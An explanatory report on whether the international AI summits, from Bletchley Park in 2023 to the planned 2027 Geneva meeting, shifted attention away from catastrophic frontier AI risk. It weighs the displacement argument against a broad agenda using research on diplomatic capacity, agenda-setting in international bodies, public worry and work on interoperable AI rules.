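# Diplomatic attention and the drift of AI summits away from catastrophic risk

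## The summits and the argument about them

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on how to govern artificial intelligence. Governments, AI companies, researchers and some civil society groups attend. The host government picks the themes and, until 2026, also picked the guests. Each summit so far has ended with a non-binding declaration or statement that governments can endorse or decline. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), from the latest summit, applies the word "voluntary" to nearly every initiative it notes. Companies signed separate voluntary commitments at Seoul and New Delhi. The series does not cover military AI, and the Paris statement, which appears in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), covers only civil uses.

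The British government called the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI" (UK Government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). Frontier AI means, roughly, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. By the fourth summit, the main subjects were adoption, investment and access. People who follow the series mostly agree that this shift happened but disagree about whether it did any damage, in large part because they differ on how many subjects a limited number of diplomats can handle at once.

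### The five meetings

- Bletchley Park, England, 1–2 November 2023. Britain capped attendance at the AI Safety Summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. The talks centred on the dangers of the most advanced models.
- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024. South Korea and Britain hosted jointly, and leaders put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as goals in the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit.
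- Paris, 10–11 February 2025. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, with innovation, culture, the environment and access as its main themes. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.
- New Delhi, February 2026. India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the Global South, and it divided its work among seven groups, one of them on safe and trusted AI. It was also the first summit open to people without an invitation, as Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, report, and it recorded some 600,000 participants.
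- Geneva, 21–22 June 2027. Switzerland plans the fifth summit around two priorities, prosperity from AI and its trustworthy use, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs.

The same governments also send people to several other forums. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, counted the meetings held over roughly six weeks that summer. In mid-June, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had lunch with the heads of AI companies at Évian. In early July, the United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where all 193 member states were entitled to a seat. The UN's Independent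 International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, presented its first report at the Dialogue. The UN's telecommunications agency held its own AI summit the same week, and China followed with a conference in Shanghai. The G20, which adds large emerging economies to the G7, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with its own AI principles, also work on AI.

The summit series differed from all this in its subject, advanced AI. AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford University, wants future summits to keep that focus because no other forum deals specifically with frontier systems. A government that wants to discuss AI and jobs has half a dozen places to do it, but if the summits stop discussing frontier models, there is no obvious forum to replace them.

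### What the terms mean

In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. The threshold rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it by 2026.

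The same governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models and were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance of such harm on a mass scale, whether because someone uses a model to build a biological weapon or because people lose control of the system. Frontier security work is the diplomatic and technical effort to reduce that risk. It includes agreeing on thresholds beyond which a risk is unacceptable, testing models against them, and telling other governments when something goes wrong. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study the dangers of advanced models, do much of the testing. Britain and the United States set up the first of these institutes in late 2023.

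Interoperability, which means making different countries' AI rules, tests or standards work together without making them identical, became a summit topic at Seoul. For instance, if two countries with different laws both accept the same safety test, a developer needs to run it only once. The topic is hard to assign to either side of the dispute. Officials can pursue it to lower the cost of trade or to let one institute use another's test results, and the leaders at Seoul cited both the benefits and the risks of AI as reasons for it.

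### The displacement argument

Agenda drift is a gradual change in what a forum works on, without any decision to abandon its original purpose. Displacement is the stronger claim that work on one subject shrank because another subject took the capacity it needed. The argument that displacement happened at the summits has four premises.

1. Diplomatic capacity is scarce. Governments have only so many officials, technical experts and hours of leaders' attention for international talks on AI.
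2. New subjects draw on the same capacity. Talks on jobs, access or compatible rules occupy people who would otherwise work on frontier security, or they compete for the same ministers.
3. Frontier security work is what loses when the agenda fills up.
4. A narrower agenda would have achieved more against catastrophic risk than the broad one did.

All four steps of the argument have to hold. Suppose an education ministry sends its own staff to a session on AI literacy. The agenda has grown, but nobody has left the discussions of model testing, so the argument fails at the second step.

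Lucia Velasco's *The AI Summit Series*, a post written for the research group GovAI before the Paris meeting, makes the clearest case that diplomatic attention is scarce. She argues that senior representatives cannot attend every AI event and will skip those without a distinct purpose. Even within one summit, they cannot engage deeply with several workstreams, so they either spread their attention thinly or neglect some workstreams. She adds that a less wealthy host will struggle to find the resources for every part of a wide agenda, and that commitments on many topics accumulate until nobody can keep track of them.

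That reasoning doesn't explain why frontier security in particular would lose out, though, since thin attention would hurt talks on jobs just as much. Critics who claim that it did rely mainly on what happened in Paris. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence and security institute RUSI, that presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks moved to hotels around the city. Discussion of the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, took place in a back room. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet add in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the official programme left out any follow-up on the frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul.

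These accounts are good evidence that safety lost its place in Paris, but weaker evidence that other subjects crowded it out. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction", and Ó hÉigeartaigh himself describes discussion of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". A host who considers a subject science fiction would leave it off even a short agenda. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a commentary published by the London institute Chatham House during the New Delhi summit, comes closer to describing displacement. Chatham House observed that safety and security had once defined the agenda but now had to compete with promises to speed up and spread AI. It predicted that overcrowding would keep the main track from making tangible progress on international governance.

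The claim that a narrower agenda would have achieved more is the hardest to check, because the Paris summit did not have one. Velasco points to the first two summits, whose successes mostly concerned advanced AI. That is suggestive, but both took place before the Trump administration came to office and sent Vice President JD Vance to Paris to speak against regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in his RUSI piece that Washington would find a narrow focus easier to accept, since controls on a few advanced models do not require burdensome rules across the whole of society. That is a plausible guess, but at New Delhi the US delegation objected to any mechanism aimed at global governance of AI, which would seem to include narrow ones.

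Critics also differ on the remedy. AIGI proposes splitting each summit into two tracks, one for high-stakes safety and governance and one for wider public-interest questions. Campos and Touzet support the idea, with a new forum as the fallback. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it would be a mistake to put extreme risk back on the same programme as AI acceleration and social harms, and wants dedicated channels for security. Chatham House prefers small expert or regional gatherings whose results larger meetings can adopt later. If diplomatic attention is scarce, two tracks help only when governments send different people to each. Splitting the summit would change little beyond the timetable if one overworked delegation had to cover both.

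### The counterargument

Defenders of a broad agenda can grant that attention is limited and still argue that breadth keeps states in the talks until their consent is needed. On this view, harm from frontier AI can cross any border, so a serious agreement to prevent it will at some point need the consent of many states, including states that build no frontier models. Most of those states first want computing power, trained people, and tools that work in their languages. If a forum offers them nothing on these subjects, they have little reason to come. When others later ask them to accept limits or inspections, they will have had no part in designing them, and they may by then have joined some other body.

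Written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue give some evidence of what governments want. Before the event, organisers gathered more than 1,500 submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before.

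The idea was also present at Bletchley, the narrowest of the summits. In the declaration the UK Government published, the governments there resolved to sustain an inclusive global dialogue "as part of ensuring wider international cooperation on AI". Two of the critics, Campos and Touzet, supply a precedent in their RUSI piece, the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear technology, where governments shared knowledge about civilian uses. They credit such conferences with drawing attention to nuclear safety and helping to create an international forum on nuclear governance during the Cold War. Technical people first came together to discuss the benefits of nuclear technology, and discussion of its dangers followed. Defenders of a broad AI agenda hope for something similar, although the nuclear conferences concentrated on technical exchange and the recent AI summits have covered much more.

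The strength of the counterargument depends on whose consent is needed and when. The UN panel found that the United States and China hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. If the urgent task is to restrain the developers of the most dangerous models, a handful of governments could do most of it, and keeping ninety others engaged might be worth little for now. But if dangerous capabilities spread quickly to cheaper models that anyone can run, the cooperation of those ninety would matter much sooner. The two sides could therefore disagree about the agenda even if they agreed about diplomats' workload.

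### Who holds which view

The critics include researchers on AI governance, think-tank writers and campaigners. RUSI published both of its commentaries as their authors' own views, not the institute's. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called in 2023 for a pause in the training of giant AI models, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement. CSIS reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called Paris a "missed opportunity". *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, by the blogger Zvi, collects similar reactions, including Peter Wildeford's complaint that the French statement had derailed the momentum of the earlier summits. Most of these critics object to the drift but do not commit to all four premises of the displacement argument.

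ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, shares the critics' priorities but has focused on national politics. In just over a year it briefed over 200 parliamentarians, and more than 110 British lawmakers joined its coalition. Its campaign concerns what governments should worry about, and it would make sense whether or not summit diplomats were short of time.

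On the other side, the fullest defence comes from Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that spreading AI's benefits is a legitimate organising principle for global cooperation in its own right, and should not have to wait until governments have dealt with safety. This goes further than the argument from consent, because they would want breadth even if it did nothing for later safety talks. Tejas Bharadwaj's essay in the collection also addresses safety. He notes that a working group at New Delhi proposed a shared repository for testing AI systems in the Global South, and he wants the next summit to negotiate an international mechanism for addressing the risks. Carnegie India had a stake in the New Delhi summit as a knowledge partner to one of its working groups.

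A commentary on eTrade for all, a UN-backed site on digital trade, praised the Paris summit for turning from speculative long-term dangers to jobs, innovation and the public good. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, also welcomes the move away from existential risk, but he counts chemical and biological weapons and offensive cyber capabilities among the real dangers and wants government institutes to keep testing models for them. He agrees with the RUSI paper on most frontier security work, but he considers loss of human control a far-fetched distraction, while the RUSI paper treats it as one of the main reasons to hold the summits.

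Alanoca and Okolo fit neither camp. In their account, civil society organisations lost out at New Delhi, where organisers kept them away from the main discussions while technology executives took the stage. They say the official summits have narrowed towards innovation and promoting national AI champions, while both safety and ethics have moved to events outside the main programme.

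## What is scarce: time, staff and leaders' attention

The displacement argument assumes that diplomatic capacity, or bandwidth, is scarce. That capacity consists of time, staff and leaders' attention, which grow at very different speeds. A host can add a day to a summit at fairly short notice, but training an official who can negotiate about the testing of AI models takes years. Leaders' attention is the hardest to expand because each country has only one head of government.

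### Hours, officials and leaders

Agenda hours are the easiest to expand. A host can lengthen the meeting, run sessions side by side, or hold smaller meetings between summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo for AIGI, proposes an annual summit plus smaller interim meetings, where ministers and technical experts would check progress on earlier promises and prepare the next summit. But each added session needs someone from each government who knows the subject.

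Such people are scarce and unevenly spread. Velasco and colleagues point out that the hosts of the early summits had expertise in advanced AI safety, and that later hosts may have less. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, explain why many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America cannot simply hire such experts. Universities there offer more AI courses than they used to, but many lack advanced computing, up-to-date curricula and specialist teachers, and technology companies in richer countries hire trained people away with better pay. Okolo and Raji are describing researchers and engineers, but a foreign ministry that wants someone who understands model testing has to recruit from the same small group, probably at a lower salary.

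Some remedies work faster than education. A government can borrow an expert from a university, or agree with its neighbours that one delegation will follow a subject for all of them. Velasco and colleagues propose keeping a small core team in place from one summit to the next and choosing hosts two years ahead, so that no host starts from nothing. This would help hosts a good deal, but would do less for a three-person delegation whose government only attends.

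Leaders' attention barely expands. A head of government can hand AI to a minister, but summits bring in leaders because leaders can overrule ministries and put pressure on companies. Velasco and colleagues credit the involvement of heads of state with encouraging companies to give safety a higher priority. Just before the Paris summit, they also warned that the growing number of forums could reduce political attention to the series and cause its focus to drift. The warning fits what came later, but it was a forecast, and the drift could have had other causes.

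### Twelve hours with ministers

An example with invented numbers shows how these shortages interact. Suppose that ministers have 12 hours together, and that each subject needs half an hour for opening statements and for getting everyone to the same point in the text before discussion starts. If *n* subjects share the time equally, each gets 12/*n* − 0.5 hours of discussion. A single subject gets 11.5 hours. Seven subjects, the number of working groups at New Delhi, get about 1.2 hours each.

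| Arrangement (invented figures) | Frontier security | Each other subject |
|---|---|---|
| One subject | 11 h 30 min | none |
| Seven subjects, equal shares | 1 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min |
| Seven subjects, half the discussion time reserved for frontier security | 4 h 15 min | about 42 min |
| Seven subjects, set-up cut to 10 minutes each | 1 h 33 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Two rooms, a different minister in each, frontier security alone in one | 11 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min |

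Most of the loss comes from dividing the time among seven subjects. Even with no set-up, each would get only 1.7 hours, so better preparation of the sessions adds just 20 minutes. Reserving time for frontier security adds more, but takes that time from everything else on the agenda.

Parallel rooms give frontier security its 11.5 hours back and give the other six subjects more time too, but only if every government sends two ministers, or one minister and a deputy who can commit the government. A delegation with only one qualified person still has 12 hours of that person's time. If she divides it equally among the seven subjects, she is back to about 1.2 hours on each, and she misses whatever the other room decides while she is away.

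Extra staff can matter more before the summit than during it. Suppose one official can spend 200 hours preparing. If a government has a separate official for each of the seven subjects, each subject gets 200 hours, and 73 minutes may be enough for ministers to settle the two or three points that remain. If one official covers all seven, each subject gets less than 29 hours, and adding a day to the summit would not change that.

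The arithmetic doesn't account for how much ministers can achieve in an hour. If they could agree on a risk threshold in one hour and would spend the other ten repeating their positions, a wider agenda does little harm. If an agreement needs four uninterrupted hours, 73 minutes will produce only a paragraph of general language, and nearly all the value of the longer talks is lost. The arithmetic also assumes that the host wants frontier security on the agenda at all.

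### Why agendas stay still and then jump

Political scientists have studied limited attention for decades, mostly in national governments. The leading theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in 1993 and later developed, starts from the observation that a government faces more problems than it can attend to. Its specialised parts can work on many subjects at once, but its top decision-makers have to take the most pressing ones more or less in turn.

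Decision-makers tend to discount news of a problem because their agenda is already full and changing course is hard. They may need a majority or unanimity, or have to reopen a bargain that took years to strike. Jones and Baumgartner call these obstacles institutional friction. While friction keeps the agenda from changing, policy falls further out of step with the world. Eventually the pressure passes a threshold, or a sudden event pushes the subject up the agenda, and attention jumps by much more than steady adjustment would have required. The theory is called punctuated equilibrium because long periods of calm alternate with abrupt change.

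Researchers test the theory by sorting an institution's decisions by subject, calculating each subject's share of the total each year, and measuring the percentage change in that share from one year to the next. If human rights rises from 4% of resolutions to 6%, its share has grown by 50%. An institution that adjusted smoothly to incoming news would produce changes that follow a bell curve, with many moderate shifts. The theory predicts more changes close to zero, and more very large ones, than a bell curve would have. A statistic called L-kurtosis, which is 0.123 for a bell curve, is higher when the distribution has a taller peak and fatter tails.

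Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg (2017), in *Stability and change in international policy-making*, applied the test to five international organisations with broad remits and found the pattern in all five. An earlier conference version with the same title (Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, 2016) gives the details. They collected 18,523 decisions, mostly from 1980 to 2015, and used keyword counts to assign each to one of 16 subjects. They also gave each organisation a friction score, which rose with stricter voting rules, more members and greater differences among them.

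| Organisation | Members | Friction score | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 28 | 4 | 0.228 |
| Organization of American States | 35 | 6 | 0.301 |
| African Union | 54 | 8 | 0.305 |
| Organisation of Islamic Cooperation | 57 | 11 | 0.345 |
| United Nations | 193 | 13 | 0.355 |

The two columns on the right have a correlation of 0.93. For comparison, bills and laws in Denmark, Belgium and the United States score between 0.25 and 0.29, so the larger international bodies shift their agendas more abruptly than national legislatures do. Their agendas are also concentrated. The five biggest subjects accounted for 83% of the UN General Assembly's resolutions, and science and technology for 2%.

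This is decent evidence that international bodies process subjects unevenly, but weaker evidence that subjects take capacity from each other. Five organisations are very few for a correlation. Shares also have to add up to 100%, so one subject's share can rise and the others' fall even if nobody did less work on anything. The total number of decisions was not fixed either. Lundgren and colleagues found large swings in each body's output, including a surge at the UN from the mid-1980s and a peak at the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation in 2003. Wars and financial crises also come in bursts, and might cause some of the jumps regardless of how many staff an organisation had. Comparing the organisations reduces this last concern a little, since all five existed through the same decades and still differed.

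The theory also fits the AI summits imperfectly. The friction score describes bodies with fixed members and voting rules, whereas a summit host can change the themes without a vote. If the theory is right, the summit agenda should therefore change easily, in either direction. Four meetings are too few to tell whether it changed gradually or suddenly.

### The European Council as a closer comparison

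The European Council, where the heads of state or government of the EU's members meet, resembles the summits in more respects. Its members are leaders, its conclusions set a political direction instead of making law, and until December 2009 the chair rotated among countries every six months. Alexandrova Petrova (2014) reprints a study of the Council's first 36 years, written with Marcello Carammia and Arco Timmermans, in *Agenda Setting in the European Council*. They and their student coders sorted every statement in 112 sets of conclusions from 1975 to 2010, more than 40,000 in all, into one of 21 subjects.

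The L-kurtosis was 0.33, well above that of a bell curve. Three core subjects (foreign affairs, the economy and the running of the EU itself) took almost half of the leaders' attention over the whole period, and between 27% and 77% in any one year. These three never disappeared from the conclusions, but most of the other 18 subjects did so several times, sometimes for an entire year. When attention to a subject suddenly rose by 500% or more, leaders usually made room by cutting back several others or dropping them.

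That is what displacement would look like, and it happened at the level of government where attention is hardest to expand. But the same study contains evidence against treating the agenda as a fixed container. To measure how widely leaders spread their attention, Alexandrova Petrova and her co-authors used a statistic called entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is each subject's share of the agenda, and the sum runs over all 21 subjects. H is zero if leaders discuss only one subject, and 3.04 if they give all 21 equal space. It rose from below 2 in the early years to above 2.5 in recent ones. H was highest in 1986, at 2.68, which is what nearly 15 equally discussed subjects would produce. It was lowest in 1987, at 1.64, equivalent to about five. Leaders quarrelled over money that year and agreed on only one set of conclusions.

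In general, the longer the conclusions were, the broader the agenda was. From the 2000s leaders also met more often, which let them respond to events without dropping so many subjects for a whole year. According to a summary by the Comparative Agendas Project, a research network that tracks political agendas, Carammia, Sebastiaan Princen and Timmermans later found that the subjects changed little between 1975 and 2011, while leaders moved from selecting particular issues towards monitoring issues routinely.

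So leaders' capacity did grow, but over decades, in an institution with regular meetings and other EU bodies to carry out its decisions. A forum that widens its agenda without similar growth in capacity seems more likely to drop subjects. Attendance at the AI summits grew after Bletchley, but higher attendance does not give ministers more time.

Alexandrova Petrova and her co-authors point out that when a subject leaves the European Council's agenda, leaders may have passed it to another body, which then does more work on it than before. Frontier security could in principle leave a summit's agenda in the same way, with AI safety institutes carrying on the technical work, or it could leave because nobody wants to deal with it. A summit's programme alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

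### How many forums a government has to staff

A government's workload also depends on how many forums it takes part in. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory body on AI counted participation in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all seven, and 118 belonged to none. Draft UN slides list the seven countries as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, the members of the G7. They also show that another 68 countries belonged to some of the initiatives, 44 of them to only one or two.

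The memberships on the slides add up to 211, spread across the 75 countries that had joined anything. The G7 countries held 49 of them, or nearly a quarter. On this measure, the governments best able to carry the load also have the most of it. If those governments neglected frontier security, a shortage of ministers' or leaders' time would be a more plausible explanation than a lack of people who understood the subject, since two of them had set up the first AI safety institutes.

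The 118 countries took no part in these initiatives, so the initiatives could hardly have overloaded them. Some may have lacked the staff to join and others may never have received an invitation, but the count does not show how many fall into each group. Nine of the 118 were among the top 60 countries in AI, which suggests that weak capacity was not always the reason for their absence.

The number also depends on which initiatives are counted. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. It counted a country only if its government had co-signed, so membership of the EU or the African Union alone was not enough. Signing a declaration once is also far less work than sending someone to a working group every month, so the count is a much better measure of which countries took part than of how much work it took.

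Since then, the UN's Global Dialogue has probably added to the demands on smaller governments. It gives governments that belonged to no earlier forum a first chance to be heard, but it is also another meeting for the official who covers technology, and that official may well handle telecoms and data protection too.

### Whether concern about one danger reduces concern about another

Limited time does not by itself imply that concern is limited too. The best-known claim in the AI debate that one concern crowds out another runs opposite to the displacement argument. Critics of existential-risk talk say that it distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500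 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated various outcomes. In the first study they judged whether AI was capable of causing them, in the second how likely and how serious they were, and in the third all three.

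Headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and in the first study the rating for those harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the third and largest study.

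Those are good reasons to doubt that hearing about extinction makes the public forget about bias. They are weaker evidence on whether talk of jobs and access makes people forget about catastrophe, which is what the summit critics fear. That second effect could be larger, because participants already thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and a weaker concern may be easier to push aside.

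The COVID-19 pandemic was a larger test of the same idea. Psychologists had proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about the environment shrinks when another worry grows. Research after the 2008 recession seemed to support this for climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. The fourth measure asked how serious it was for "you and your family", and the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger future threat to the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

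What people talked about changed much more. Evensen and colleagues studied almost 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% afterwards. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that the sharing of links about climate change on Facebook in the United States fell by 80% as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires, and then fell again.

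Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention to threats, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Other researchers have reported that climate worry fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts, and the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the overall evidence mixed.

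Officials at the summits can stay worried about a risk while giving it less attention. A minister can be as frightened of an engineered pandemic as she was at Bletchley and still spend the week on data centres. If attention is scarce, asking officials whether they still care about catastrophic risk would not reveal the problem, and their diaries would be better evidence.

### Why diplomats may differ from the public

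*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, extends the question from the public to political leaders. It finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate AI concerns held up or even grew as discussion of existential risk increased. That is a fair reply to people who say one subject drove the other out of public debate, but it is less informative about summits. Public attention to both subjects can grow when interest in AI as a whole is rising, whereas time on a summit's programme is fixed, so giving more to one subject leaves less for the other.

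The surveys have a related weakness. Participants can rate every danger ten out of ten, while a delegation has to decide which sentence to fight for in the final text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers this dispute, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. They are worried about different subjects than the summit critics are, but they also place the problem in institutions.

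Institutions might cope with added subjects better than individuals do. Diplomats work from instructions, and a specialist in biological weapons keeps working on that subject whatever the labour ministry is discussing. A large government can keep adding subjects for a long time before anyone has to drop existing work, but a small one reaches that point as soon as two meetings need the same official at the same time.

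Dividing work among staff stops helping at the level of heads of government. Staff can brief a leader on seven subjects, but she still has to choose which one to raise in a twenty-minute meeting with another leader. Her choice depends on voters and allies as well as on how dangerous she thinks each subject is.

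## Whether work on compatible rules competes with security work

The second premise of the displacement argument is that new subjects draw on the same capacity as frontier security work. This is easier to test on one subject than on a whole agenda, and interoperability is a suitable one because it covers both market rules and safety tests. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) write in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, that compatible rules are meant to ease trade, help new companies enter the market and stop firms from shopping around among regulators. Lawyers and trade officials could do most of that work, but making two countries' safety tests comparable takes engineers who know how to run them.

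### How the subject reached the agenda

Governments have used "interoperability" in both senses, for governance frameworks and for safety work, since the Seoul summit in May 2024. In paragraph 3 of the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU recognised the importance of interoperability "between AI governance frameworks". In an annex on safety science, the same leaders said they would promote interoperability in their technical methods. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU aimed for interoperability "across AI safety activity", with their safety institutes contributing through partnerships. All three texts are in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

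In paragraph 3 the leaders also supported the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 had produced under Japan's presidency in 2023. The code is a voluntary list of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 the G7's Digital and Tech Working Group asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations applied it, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). In response, the OECD launched a public questionnaire in February 2025, in which organisations describe how they assess risks, report incidents and share information. The first round produced 25 reports according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, although Perset and Fialho Esposito mention only 20 in their analysis for the OECD.

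Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. OECD (2026) describes a simpler form for small and medium-sized firms, with different questions for those that build models and those that only use them. The framework began with developers of advanced AI but now serves a much broader group. More than 50 organisations had pledged to fill it in, including OpenAI and Microsoft but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. In its press release, the OECD gave interoperability as one aim and said that wider reporting would help AI adoption.

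The UN put the two subjects even closer together. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly's document on its scientific panel and Global Dialogue, lists seven topics for the Dialogue, with safe AI first and the interoperability of governance approaches fourth. For the first meeting, in July 2026, the UN combined these two topics in a single thematic session of just under three hours. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the title of the three-hour high-level segment the day before included interoperability but not safety.

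### Who does the work

Digital officials in G7 governments and staff at the OECD did most of the work on the Hiroshima framework. Diplomats ran the UN Dialogue, whose co-chairs were the permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, according to Tanner and colleagues. A third group runs joint safety tests. For a 2025 joint testing exercise, Australia used researchers from Data61 (the data science arm of its national science agency), a university institute and three outside organisations, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the same Australian department. Few of these researchers would otherwise have helped negotiate a G7 questionnaire.

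The overlap is easier to see between organisations than between individuals, and the clearest case is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the commerce secretary tasked CAISI in June 2025 with developing guidelines for making AI systems more secure and helping industry write voluntary standards. CAISI also represents the United States in the international network of AI safety institutes. So a single centre does the work of a standards body and a safety institute, inside a department that deals with trade. If the same specialists do both, work on industry standards leaves them less time for security testing. If CAISI has separate teams, the overlap would matter only for how the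 centre is managed.

Other governments have looser connections of the same kind. The EU's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act and also ran some of the joint cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's head of international AI policy spoke on a panel about compatible rules, which Digital Watch summarises in *WS #97 Interoperability of AI Governance*. The department also publicises the institutes' network, for example in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Singapore's institute led part of the 2025 tests while Singaporean officials, possibly the same people, were helping Japan compare the Hiroshima framework with Southeast Asian rules.

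Security agencies hardly appear in the work on compatible rules. Neither the Hiroshima work nor Australia's list of testers includes an intelligence or defence agency by name. If a government keeps its experts on biological weapons or cyberattacks in such agencies, this work probably takes little of their time. It could still take up the time of the policy officials who would have to turn those experts' warnings into a negotiating position.

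### Why compatible rules might win the competition

Even subjects with separate staffs can compete for meeting time and a place in ministers' announcements, and compatible rules have an advantage here. A minister can endorse them without asking a company to hold back a model or another government to reveal what it knows about weapons. A shared limit on dangerous capabilities might require both. The Hiroshima framework had more than 50 pledges within a day of its relaunch. Less than six weeks later, the French delegate told the UN session that 56 companies had signed up to the Hiroshima principles under France's work in the G7 (transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*). The same delegate called for independent evaluation of models before release, but gave no similar number for that.

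Compatibility also took up time in the session's first panel. The moderator asked three questions, all about compatibility or fragmentation, although the session's title began with safe and secure AI. Five speakers shared 25 minutes, with three minutes for each answer, and a member of the UN's scientific panel ran out of time before finishing hers. Afterwards the Dialogue's co-chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement. As outlined in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one includes "inclusive and interoperable approaches" and none mentions severe risks.

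But some speakers used the time on compatibility to talk about safety. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates pointed out that governments have no shared system for reporting AI incidents, so the lesson from a failure in one country may never reach regulators in another. This is a problem for both interoperability and frontier security. Seema Malhotra, a British Foreign Office minister on the second panel, answered a question about common standards by describing the test methods of Britain's AI Security Institute. A separate session on frontier security might have covered these topics in more depth but drawn a smaller audience.

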